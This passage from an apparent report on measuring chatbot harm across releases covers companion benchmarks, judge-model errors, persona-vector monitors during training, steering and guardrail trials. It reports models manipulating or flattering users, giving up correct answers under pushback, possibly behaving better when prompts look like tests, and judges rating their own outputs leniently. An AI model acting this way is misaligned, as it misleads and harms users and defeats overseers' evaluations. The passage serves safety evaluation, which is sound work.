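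Companies are unlikely to tell their chatbots to disregard wellbeing, so a developer could use the same design with a more plausible instruction, such as keeping users interested. The developer could then check whether the new checkpoint disregards wellbeing more readily than the old one.

The most recent of these tests is CompanionEval, from *CompanionSafe* (Liao, Li and colleagues, 2026). It has 1,300 settings, each combining a simulated user, a companion character and a situation that tests for one of 13 kinds of harm, such as manipulation or encouraging self-harm. The table shows the percentage of conversations in which each of the seven models released in 2026 behaved harmfully at least once.

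| Model | One turn | Seven turns |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 1.2 | 5.4 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 3.5 | 8.1 |
| GLM 5.3 Flash | 3.7 | 9.6 |
| MiMo V2.6 Pro | 2.7 | 9.9 |
| MiniMax-M3 | 2.6 | 18.5 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 9.0 | 32.2 |
| Doubao Seed 2.0 Lite | 23.2 | 51.1 |

Across all ten models in the study, including three older ones, the average rose from 9.8% to 28.1%. A longer conversation gives a model more chances to fail, so this rise doesn't show that replies became more dangerous as conversations went on. If each reply had an independent 9.8% chance of being harmful, 51% of seven-turn conversations would contain at least one harmful reply. Longer tests do find more failures, however. In the seven-turn conversations that contained a harmful reply, the first one came after the opening turn 84% of the time.

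These failure rates come from simulated users who deliberately pressed for harmful replies, and they depend on which model simulates the user. In a smaller comparison with three chatbots, the rate was 5.1% when GPT-4o mini simulated the user and 18.7% when Gemini 3.8 Flash did. A developer comparing checkpoints should therefore use the same model to simulate the user each time.

A low average failure rate can also hide a weakness in one category, though the test's definition of harm is sometimes debatable. GPT-5.6 Luna did best overall but failed 27% of the time on "infidelity", which includes expressing love for someone other than the user. A companion that claimed to love only the user would pass this part of the test but might make users more dependent.

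### Whether scores predict harm to people

For ELEPHANT, DelusionEval and CompanionEval, researchers checked whether people labelled replies the same way as the judge models. They did not check whether models with worse scores harm more users. In *Sycophancy Claims about Language Models*, Batzner, Stocker and colleagues make the related criticism that sycophancy researchers don't evaluate how people perceive the replies.

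The tests best supported by evidence measure whether a model tells users they are right. In the *Science* experiments, people who were told this were less willing to repair a relationship. A warm tone made no difference in those experiments, so a rise in ELEPHANT's moral sycophancy score should worry a developer more than a rise in gentle wording.

DelusionEval draws on chatbot conversations with people who were harmed, so the behaviours it tests for are relevant. But without similar conversations with people who weren't harmed, it can't show which behaviours contributed to the harm. There is even less reason to treat companionship scores as measures of harm, because in Kirk's trial, four weeks with a relationship-seeking chatbot increased attachment without changing average emotional health. To find out what a score predicts, researchers would have to give people chatbot versions with different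 scores and follow them for weeks or longer.

### Errors by judge models

Researchers often report how well a judge model agrees with people as κ (kappa), which is 0 for agreement no better than chance and 1 for perfect agreement. Kappa was 0.57 for the judge in DelusionEval and 0.95 for Claude Sonnet 5 in CompanionEval. A judge can agree well with people overall but still perform poorly on a particular model's conversations. When Gemini 3.8 Flash judged its own conversations in CompanionEval, it called 1.6% of them unsafe, while people called 4.7% unsafe. Those percentages represent two and six of about 130 conversations, so the difference is only weak evidence that Gemini favours itself.

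Even a fairly accurate judge makes errors that make rare harm much harder to detect. Suppose it catches 90% of harmful conversations and wrongly flags 3% of harmless ones. In the earlier example, the measured rate of harm would rise from 3.9% to 4.7%, while the true rate rose from 1% to 1.98%. The developer would then need about 8,900 conversations per version instead of 2,400. Testing the vulnerable group directly would still require only about a dozen by the same formula.

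If the judge makes the same errors on both versions, the comparison remains fair, though less sensitive. It is a bigger problem if training changes replies in a way that changes the judge's errors. The judge may misclassify a warmer tone as sycophancy, or miss harm that has become subtler. A developer that used one judge to filter training data should test with a different one, because training may have favoured the harmful replies that the first judge missed.

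The judge's ratings can also depend on the information it is given about the user. Williams and colleagues found that their judge rated encouragement to overspend or overeat as harmful only when it was also shown that the user was gullible. Human reviewers should therefore check a random sample of replies from both versions, including replies the judge rated safe, using the same information about the user that the chatbot had.

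### Tests that models recognize or train on

A model may behave better when a prompt looks like a test. Moore and colleagues warn that their transcripts could contain clues that they are part of a test, because the anonymizing software sometimes replaced real names with fictional full names and professional titles, which look odd in a casual chat. If a new checkpoint detects these clues more reliably than the old one, a comparison could show an improvement that does not occur in real use.

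Developers can check whether a chatbot behaves better when a prompt looks like a test by rewriting some prompts to look more natural and others to look more like tests. If the new version of the chatbot behaves worse on the natural prompts but the earlier version does not, the new version's good score is suspect. Recent conversations from consenting users, with names carefully replaced, would make more realistic prompts than invented stories.

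A good score also means less once developers have trained on the test. Kran and colleagues suggest fine-tuning models against DarkBench to remove manipulative behaviour. This might help, but developers could then no longer use DarkBench to tell whether the improvement extends beyond the kinds of prompts it contains.

A detector of unsafe replies can perform much worse on unfamiliar material. Liao and colleagues trained one on failures from CompanionEval. Its F1 score, which is high only if a detector catches most unsafe replies and raises few false alarms, was 77 out of 100 on new examples from the same benchmark but 42 and 59 on two collections of real companion conversations. Differences in how common unsafe replies were may explain part of the drop. The detector still did better on both collections than the general-purpose one it was based on, so training on test failures can be useful.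 But the developer then needs to judge the result on a separate set of prompts written by people who had no part in the training, and to replace that set once the team has used it to choose between versions.

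## Signals from training and from trial releases

Developers test a model's outputs after they have paid to train it. Some warnings appear earlier, in the rewards, the training data and the model's activations. Others appear only once people use the new version, because a simulated conversation can't show whether someone will regret following a chatbot's advice.

### Checking what the reward favours

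Before training starts, a developer can check the covariance condition by comparing how the reward model scores harmful and harmless replies from the current model. It needs to compare them separately for each group of users, because harmful replies may score higher in one group and lower in another, and these differences can cancel out when the groups are combined.

Suppose one reply in ten is harmful, whoever the user is. For 95% of users, harmful replies score 0.02 lower than harmless ones, and for the other 5% they score 0.38 higher. The average gap is 0.95 × (−0.02) + 0.05 × 0.38 = 0, so an audit of the whole sample would find no link between harm and score. But if the chatbot can tell the groups apart, training with the same pressure as in the heart medication example (b = 5) lowers the harmful share to 9% for the majority and raises it to 43% for the minority.

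Averages hide differences in real preference data too. Bhattacharjee and colleagues compared conversations by how much was at stake for the user. In Chatbot Arena, the preference for the more agreeable reply rose from 8 percentage points in low-stakes conversations to 16 in high-stakes ones, but in Anthropic's dataset it fell from 12.5 to 3.

If the current model rarely gives harmful replies, the developer can write pairs of replies to user messages, one harmful and one harmless, with similar length and tone, and count how often the reward model scores the harmful one higher. Shapira and colleagues did something similar with replies that agreed with the user and replies that corrected them. The gaps they measured on one model's replies predicted whether optimizing a different model would make it more or less sycophantic, so a developer may be able to reuse a set of pairs for later versions.

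If an AI judge supplies the reward, the developer should also read its instructions. When Bhattacharjee and colleagues trained a small model on an AI judge's scores, another model wrote the judge's instructions from a prompt that didn't mention sycophancy. Even so, the instructions for social harmony were to reward replies that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong". Training on the judge's scores raised inappropriate agreement by 3 points over 1,000 steps. The rise was only 0.3 points after 10 steps, but by step 250 it averaged 1.1 points and agreement had risen for all 20 values. Comparing early checkpoints could therefore have revealed the direction of the change when it was about a third of its final size.

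The audit should include whatever information the chatbot will have about its users. In tests of 14 models, Bhattacharjee and colleagues placed a one-paragraph profile of the user before the question. Inappropriate agreement rose by an average of 7 points, with increases ranging from 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus to 21 for GPT-4o Mini. A profile of someone else made little difference.

### Training data that look harmless

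Labelling individual replies can miss a problem spread thinly across a dataset. In *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*, Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026) studied OLMo 3, an open model whose developers published its training data and intermediate versions. One training stage used pairs of replies to make the model more likely to produce the chosen reply and less likely to produce the rejected one. When a user objected, the model abandoned 12% of its correct answers before this stage and 32% after it.

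The sycophancy had no obvious source in the preference pairs. A judge model found agreement with the user in 5.9% of chosen replies and 6.4% of rejected ones. When only one reply in a pair endorsed a user's false premise, that reply was chosen only 10.6% of the time. Removing the 60,000 most suspicious pairs didn't reduce the sycophancy.

The cause seems to be which models wrote the replies. In about half of the data, a large model wrote the chosen replies and a small one wrote the rejected replies, and the large model was 22.5 times as likely to give in when users objected. When the researchers swapped the labels in this half and trained a new model on it alone, that model gave in only 0.6% of the time. Across 15 models trained on replies from different pairs of writers, the ratio between the writers' sycophancy rates explained about three quarters of the variation in the result. A developer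 can therefore test the models that wrote the data to learn something that reading it doesn't reveal.

In *Don't Blame The Preferences*, Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) ran three sycophancy tests on three open models after each stage of training. Before preference training, the models already scored at least 92% of what they would score after it. OLMo 3's sycophancy on the factual test rose only from 60.5% to 63.8% at this stage, seemingly at odds with the jump that Blank and colleagues found. The difference may be due to the test Yang and colleagues used, in which simulated users objected up to four times with increasingly elaborate arguments. The model already gave in so often before preference training that there may have been little room for an increase. A developer would draw very different conclusions depending on which of the two teams' tests they relied on.

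### Persona vectors

In 2025, Anthropic introduced persona vectors, directions in a model's activations that correspond to traits such as sycophancy or a tendency to make things up. Nghiem, Ho and colleagues (2026), in *Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning*, use a closely related method. For each trait, they wrote five instructions that call for it and five that call for its opposite. They combined each instruction with 30 questions and recorded the model's activations just before it answered. If h₊ is the average activation with the first kind of instruction and h₋ the average with the second, the trait's direction is

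d = (h₊ − h₋) / |h₊ − h₋|

To follow a model through training, the researchers gave each checkpoint 115 neutral prompts, averaged its activations and projected the average onto d. The change in this projection since the start of training measures how far the model has moved towards the trait.

A developer can also project training data onto the sycophancy direction before training on it. The developer runs each example through the original model and counts it as sycophantic if its activations lie far along that direction. If the chosen replies in preference data lie further along it than the rejected ones, training on that data should make the model more sycophantic.

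These predictions have had mixed success. Villegas-Suarez, Freire and colleagues (2026) report in *Knowingly Wrong* that the Anthropic team found a strong correlation between how far a model moved along a persona vector during fine-tuning and how strongly it then showed the trait. Villegas-Suarez and colleagues tested whether projecting the training data onto such vectors could predict this before fine-tuning. They fine-tuned a model on wrong answers about maths, trivia, cooking and sports. The more wrong the answers were, the further the data lay along the directions for dishonesty and overconfidence, and the more often the trained model gave harmful answers to unrelated questions.

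In a second experiment, the researchers taught the model 12 false news facts in two ways. One dataset came from instructions to assert the false fact, while the other described a world in which it was true. The first dataset did more damage for 11 of the 12 facts, yet the two had similar projections onto the persona vectors. The projections indicated that the data were false, but not how much harm they would do.

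In all three of Yang and colleagues' models, the chosen replies lay further along the sycophancy direction than the rejected ones, which predicts that preference training would increase sycophancy. Training increased it in only four of nine comparisons (three models on three tests). The direction may partly reflect a cheerful tone, since the data that scored highest often contained words such as "glad" and "fun".

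### Monitoring checkpoints during training

Monitoring the model itself during training has worked better than projecting its training data, at least for severe misbehaviour. Nghiem and colleagues fine-tuned four models on material such as risky financial advice, which can make a model give harmful answers on other subjects. They called a checkpoint dangerous if more than 6% of its answers to a standard set of questions were harmful. Their monitor combined seven directions, including sycophancy, honesty and harmlessness. On held-out datasets, it missed 4 of 217 dangerous checkpoints (1.8%) and wrongly flagged 5 of 251 safe ones (2.0%). A monitor based on a single persona vector for "evil" missed 3.7% of dangerous checkpoints and wrongly flagged 25.5% of safe ones.

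When the team replaced the seven directions with ones for warmth, humour, formality and other features of style, the monitor missed 37% of dangerous checkpoints. So tracking changes in a chatbot's tone is a poor way to detect this kind of harm.

The monitor gave little advance warning. In 16 of 24 dangerous runs, it raised the alarm at the same checkpoint where the behaviour crossed the threshold. It was earlier in four runs and later in the other four. It also needs recalibration for each kind of model. It missed every dangerous checkpoint when applied unchanged to a larger Qwen model, and still missed 16% after recalibration. None of these runs trained a model for engagement, so the monitor's error rates for that kind of training are unknown.

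Any fine-tuning also moves a model's activations. *Predicting how model propensities generalize out of distribution* (2026) compared 24 versions of one model, each trained towards a different trait, and found that a drift common to all of them accounted for about half of each version's movement. A developer who makes a chatbot warmer should therefore train another version on the same conversations with unchanged replies, and subtract that version's drift from the warmer one's. Trait directions seem fairly durable, since *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) reports that directions found early in pretraining still steer the finished model.

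### Steering during training

Developers can also use persona vectors to keep a model from acquiring an unwanted trait. In preventative steering, they add the trait's vector to the model's activations during fine-tuning and remove it afterwards. Because the vector already supplies the trait, fine-tuning is less likely to build it into the model's weights.

Earlier tests of this method checked whether models stayed capable, but not whether they still refused dangerous requests. In *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering*, Tang, Murillo and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned three models on data that encourage either hallucination (making things up) or sycophancy, and steered against the same trait. The table shows the percentage of harmful requests from the HarmBench test that the models complied with.

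| Model | Hallucination data, no steering | Hallucination data, strongest steering | Sycophancy data, no steering | Sycophancy data, strongest steering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 61.0 | 22.0 | 8.2 | 11.9 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 72.3 | 4.4 | 20 | 14 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 91.2 | 6.3 | 48 | 48 |

Steering against hallucination made all three models much safer, although much of this gain may have come from restoring refusals that the hallucination data had badly weakened. Steering against sycophancy had small and inconsistent effects. Llama became less sycophantic but complied with more HarmBench requests. The percentages are consistent with a rise from 13 to 19 harmful replies out of 159 in a single training run, which could easily be chance. On another test, Llama's compliance with unsafe requests fell from 8.5% to about 6.5%, while the larger Qwen model's rose from 42% to 59%.

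General knowledge scores and coherence hardly changed in any of these runs, so a developer who steers a chatbot away from sycophancy has to repeat the refusal tests and use more than one.

### Guardrail metrics in trial releases

A guardrail metric is a measure that must not worsen in an A/B test, however much the main measure improves. OpenAI's trial of the April 2025 update to GPT-4o showed that users liked it. If OpenAI had also used a guardrail metric comparing how often the old and new versions endorsed false beliefs or bad plans, it might have found a reason not to release the update.

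For a guardrail, the developer should decide on the largest acceptable increase in harm and require the trial to rule it out. Finding no significant increase isn't enough, because a small trial will seldom find one even when harm has risen. Suppose that 0.15% of users show heightened attachment in a given week, as OpenAI has estimated, and the developer wants to rule out a doubling. With a perfect measure, the trial needs about 10,400 users per version to have an 80% chance of passing an update that has no effect on attachment. If a classifier catches 90% of attached users and wrongly flags 1% of the rest, nearly nine in ten of its flags are false, and the trial needs about 99,000 users per version. A large company can run a trial that size, but one with a few thousand users provides little evidence about rare harm.

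Some effects take longer than a typical A/B test to appear. In Kirk and colleagues' four-week trial, participants reported each week whether they had wanted to discuss problems with the chatbot between sessions, acted on its advice or used its information. People assigned to emotional conversations scored 7 points higher on this measure of reliance than people assigned to political ones in the first week and 10 points higher in the fourth, so a survey after one week would have understated the reliance.

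Delayed surveys can also ask about regret, for example whether someone who followed the chatbot's advice a month ago would do so again. Stray and colleagues kept the burden small in their social media experiment by putting one question a week, chosen at random from five, into each participant's feed. Responses to their longer surveys fell from 16,823 at sign-up to 5,700 before the election and 3,739 at the end. A company should check whether people stop answering at the same rate with both versions, since those who have a bad experience may leave.

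A long-running comparison group, which stays on an older version, can reveal changes that are too small to notice in one update. If each of five updates makes a harm 10% more common, each may pass its own test, but together they make the harm 61% more common (1.1⁵ ≈ 1.61). The developer should therefore compare every update with a fixed reference version as well as with the previous version. If the older version turns out to be more harmful, the developer has to move the group off it.

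### Measuring reliance and distress

The most detailed published method for monitoring emotional use of chatbots comes from OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab. *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (Phang, Lampe et al., 2025) describes 25 classifiers built from a language model. Five check a conversation for broad themes, such as loneliness or dependence on the chatbot. If one detects its theme, narrower classifiers check for specific signs, such as the chatbot calling the user by a pet name. The researchers ran about 36 million classifications on more than 3 million conversations without anyone reading them, and the results correlated with users' survey answers.

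The team checked each classifier against only a small set of internal examples, and describes the results as statistics about patterns of use, not precise judgments of single conversations. In one version of the method, a single flagged message is enough to flag the whole conversation, so long conversations are more likely to be flagged wrongly. If a classifier wrongly flags 1% of messages, it will flag about 5% of harmless conversations with five messages and 40% of those with fifty. An update that only made conversations longer would then seem to increase dependence. Comparing rates per message avoids this error. Developers also need to compare voice with voice and text with text, because most of the classifiers were triggered three to ten times as often in voice conversations.

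OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT responses in sensitive conversations* later estimated that an updated model gave undesired replies 65% to 80% less often across a range of mental health topics. In OpenAI's tests, the share of acceptable replies rose from 27% to 92% for psychosis and from 77% to 91% for suicide, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT safeguards for mental health conversations*.

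Outside experts found smaller improvements than OpenAI measured in its own test. DIGIT reports that the experts judged undesired replies to have fallen by 39% for psychosis, mania and similar emergencies and by 52% for suicide. The rise from 27% to 92% in OpenAI's test means failures fell by 89%. The two comparisons may have used different conversations and earlier models, but the gap is large enough that a release decision shouldn't depend on automatic scores alone.

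OpenAI is also adding emotional reliance to its baseline safety tests, according to TechBriefly's *OpenAI reveals over 1 million users discuss suicide with ChatGPT weekly* (2025). Such a test can show whether a chatbot encourages reliance, but finding out whether users become more reliant requires following them over time.

### A release rule

Before training, a developer could write a rule that combines these measurements. The thresholds in the table are illustrative, because nobody has established which scores predict harm to people.

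| Stage | Measure | On whom | Failure | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | How often the reward prefers the harmful reply in matched pairs | Each user group, with the profiles the chatbot will see | More than 10% of prompts in any group | Change the reward or the data |
| During training | Movement along trait directions, minus the drift of a neutral run | Every checkpoint | More movement than in earlier runs that proved safe | Test the checkpoint's outputs at once |
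| Before the trial | Refusals, false beliefs, harmful plans and replies to goodbyes | Simulated users, including vulnerable ones, in long conversations | The test can't rule out a rise of 2 percentage points in any kind of harm | No trial |
| During the trial | Signs of distress and reliance | All trial users, and separately those who have personal conversations | The trial can't rule out a doubling | No launch |
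| After launch | Regret, reliance and wellbeing in surveys | Random groups on the new and the reference version | Worse by 0.1 standard deviations after three months | Return to the earlier version |

The public reward models that Shapira and colleagues tested would fail at the first stage, because they scored agreement with a mistaken user higher on 30% to 40% of prompts. A change inside the model leads only to further tests, because the evidence for this signal is too weak to justify cancelling a release.

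A strict rule will also stop harmless updates. If a release has to pass five independent tests, a harmless update with an 80% chance of passing each will pass all five only about a third of the time (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33). Raising the overall chance to 90% takes about twice as many users or conversations per test. Developers who don't plan for this will see frequent false alarms and be tempted to ignore them.

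Someone who isn't responsible for growth, such as the head of safety, should have the power to stop a launch. A gain in return visits shouldn't offset a failed guardrail. Expert testers should be able to delay a launch even when no metric has failed because, as with the GPT-4o update, they may notice problems that the metrics don't capture. The team would have to investigate their concern and answer it in writing before launching. If the chief executive can overrule a stop, the board should receive the reasons and the test results before the release.
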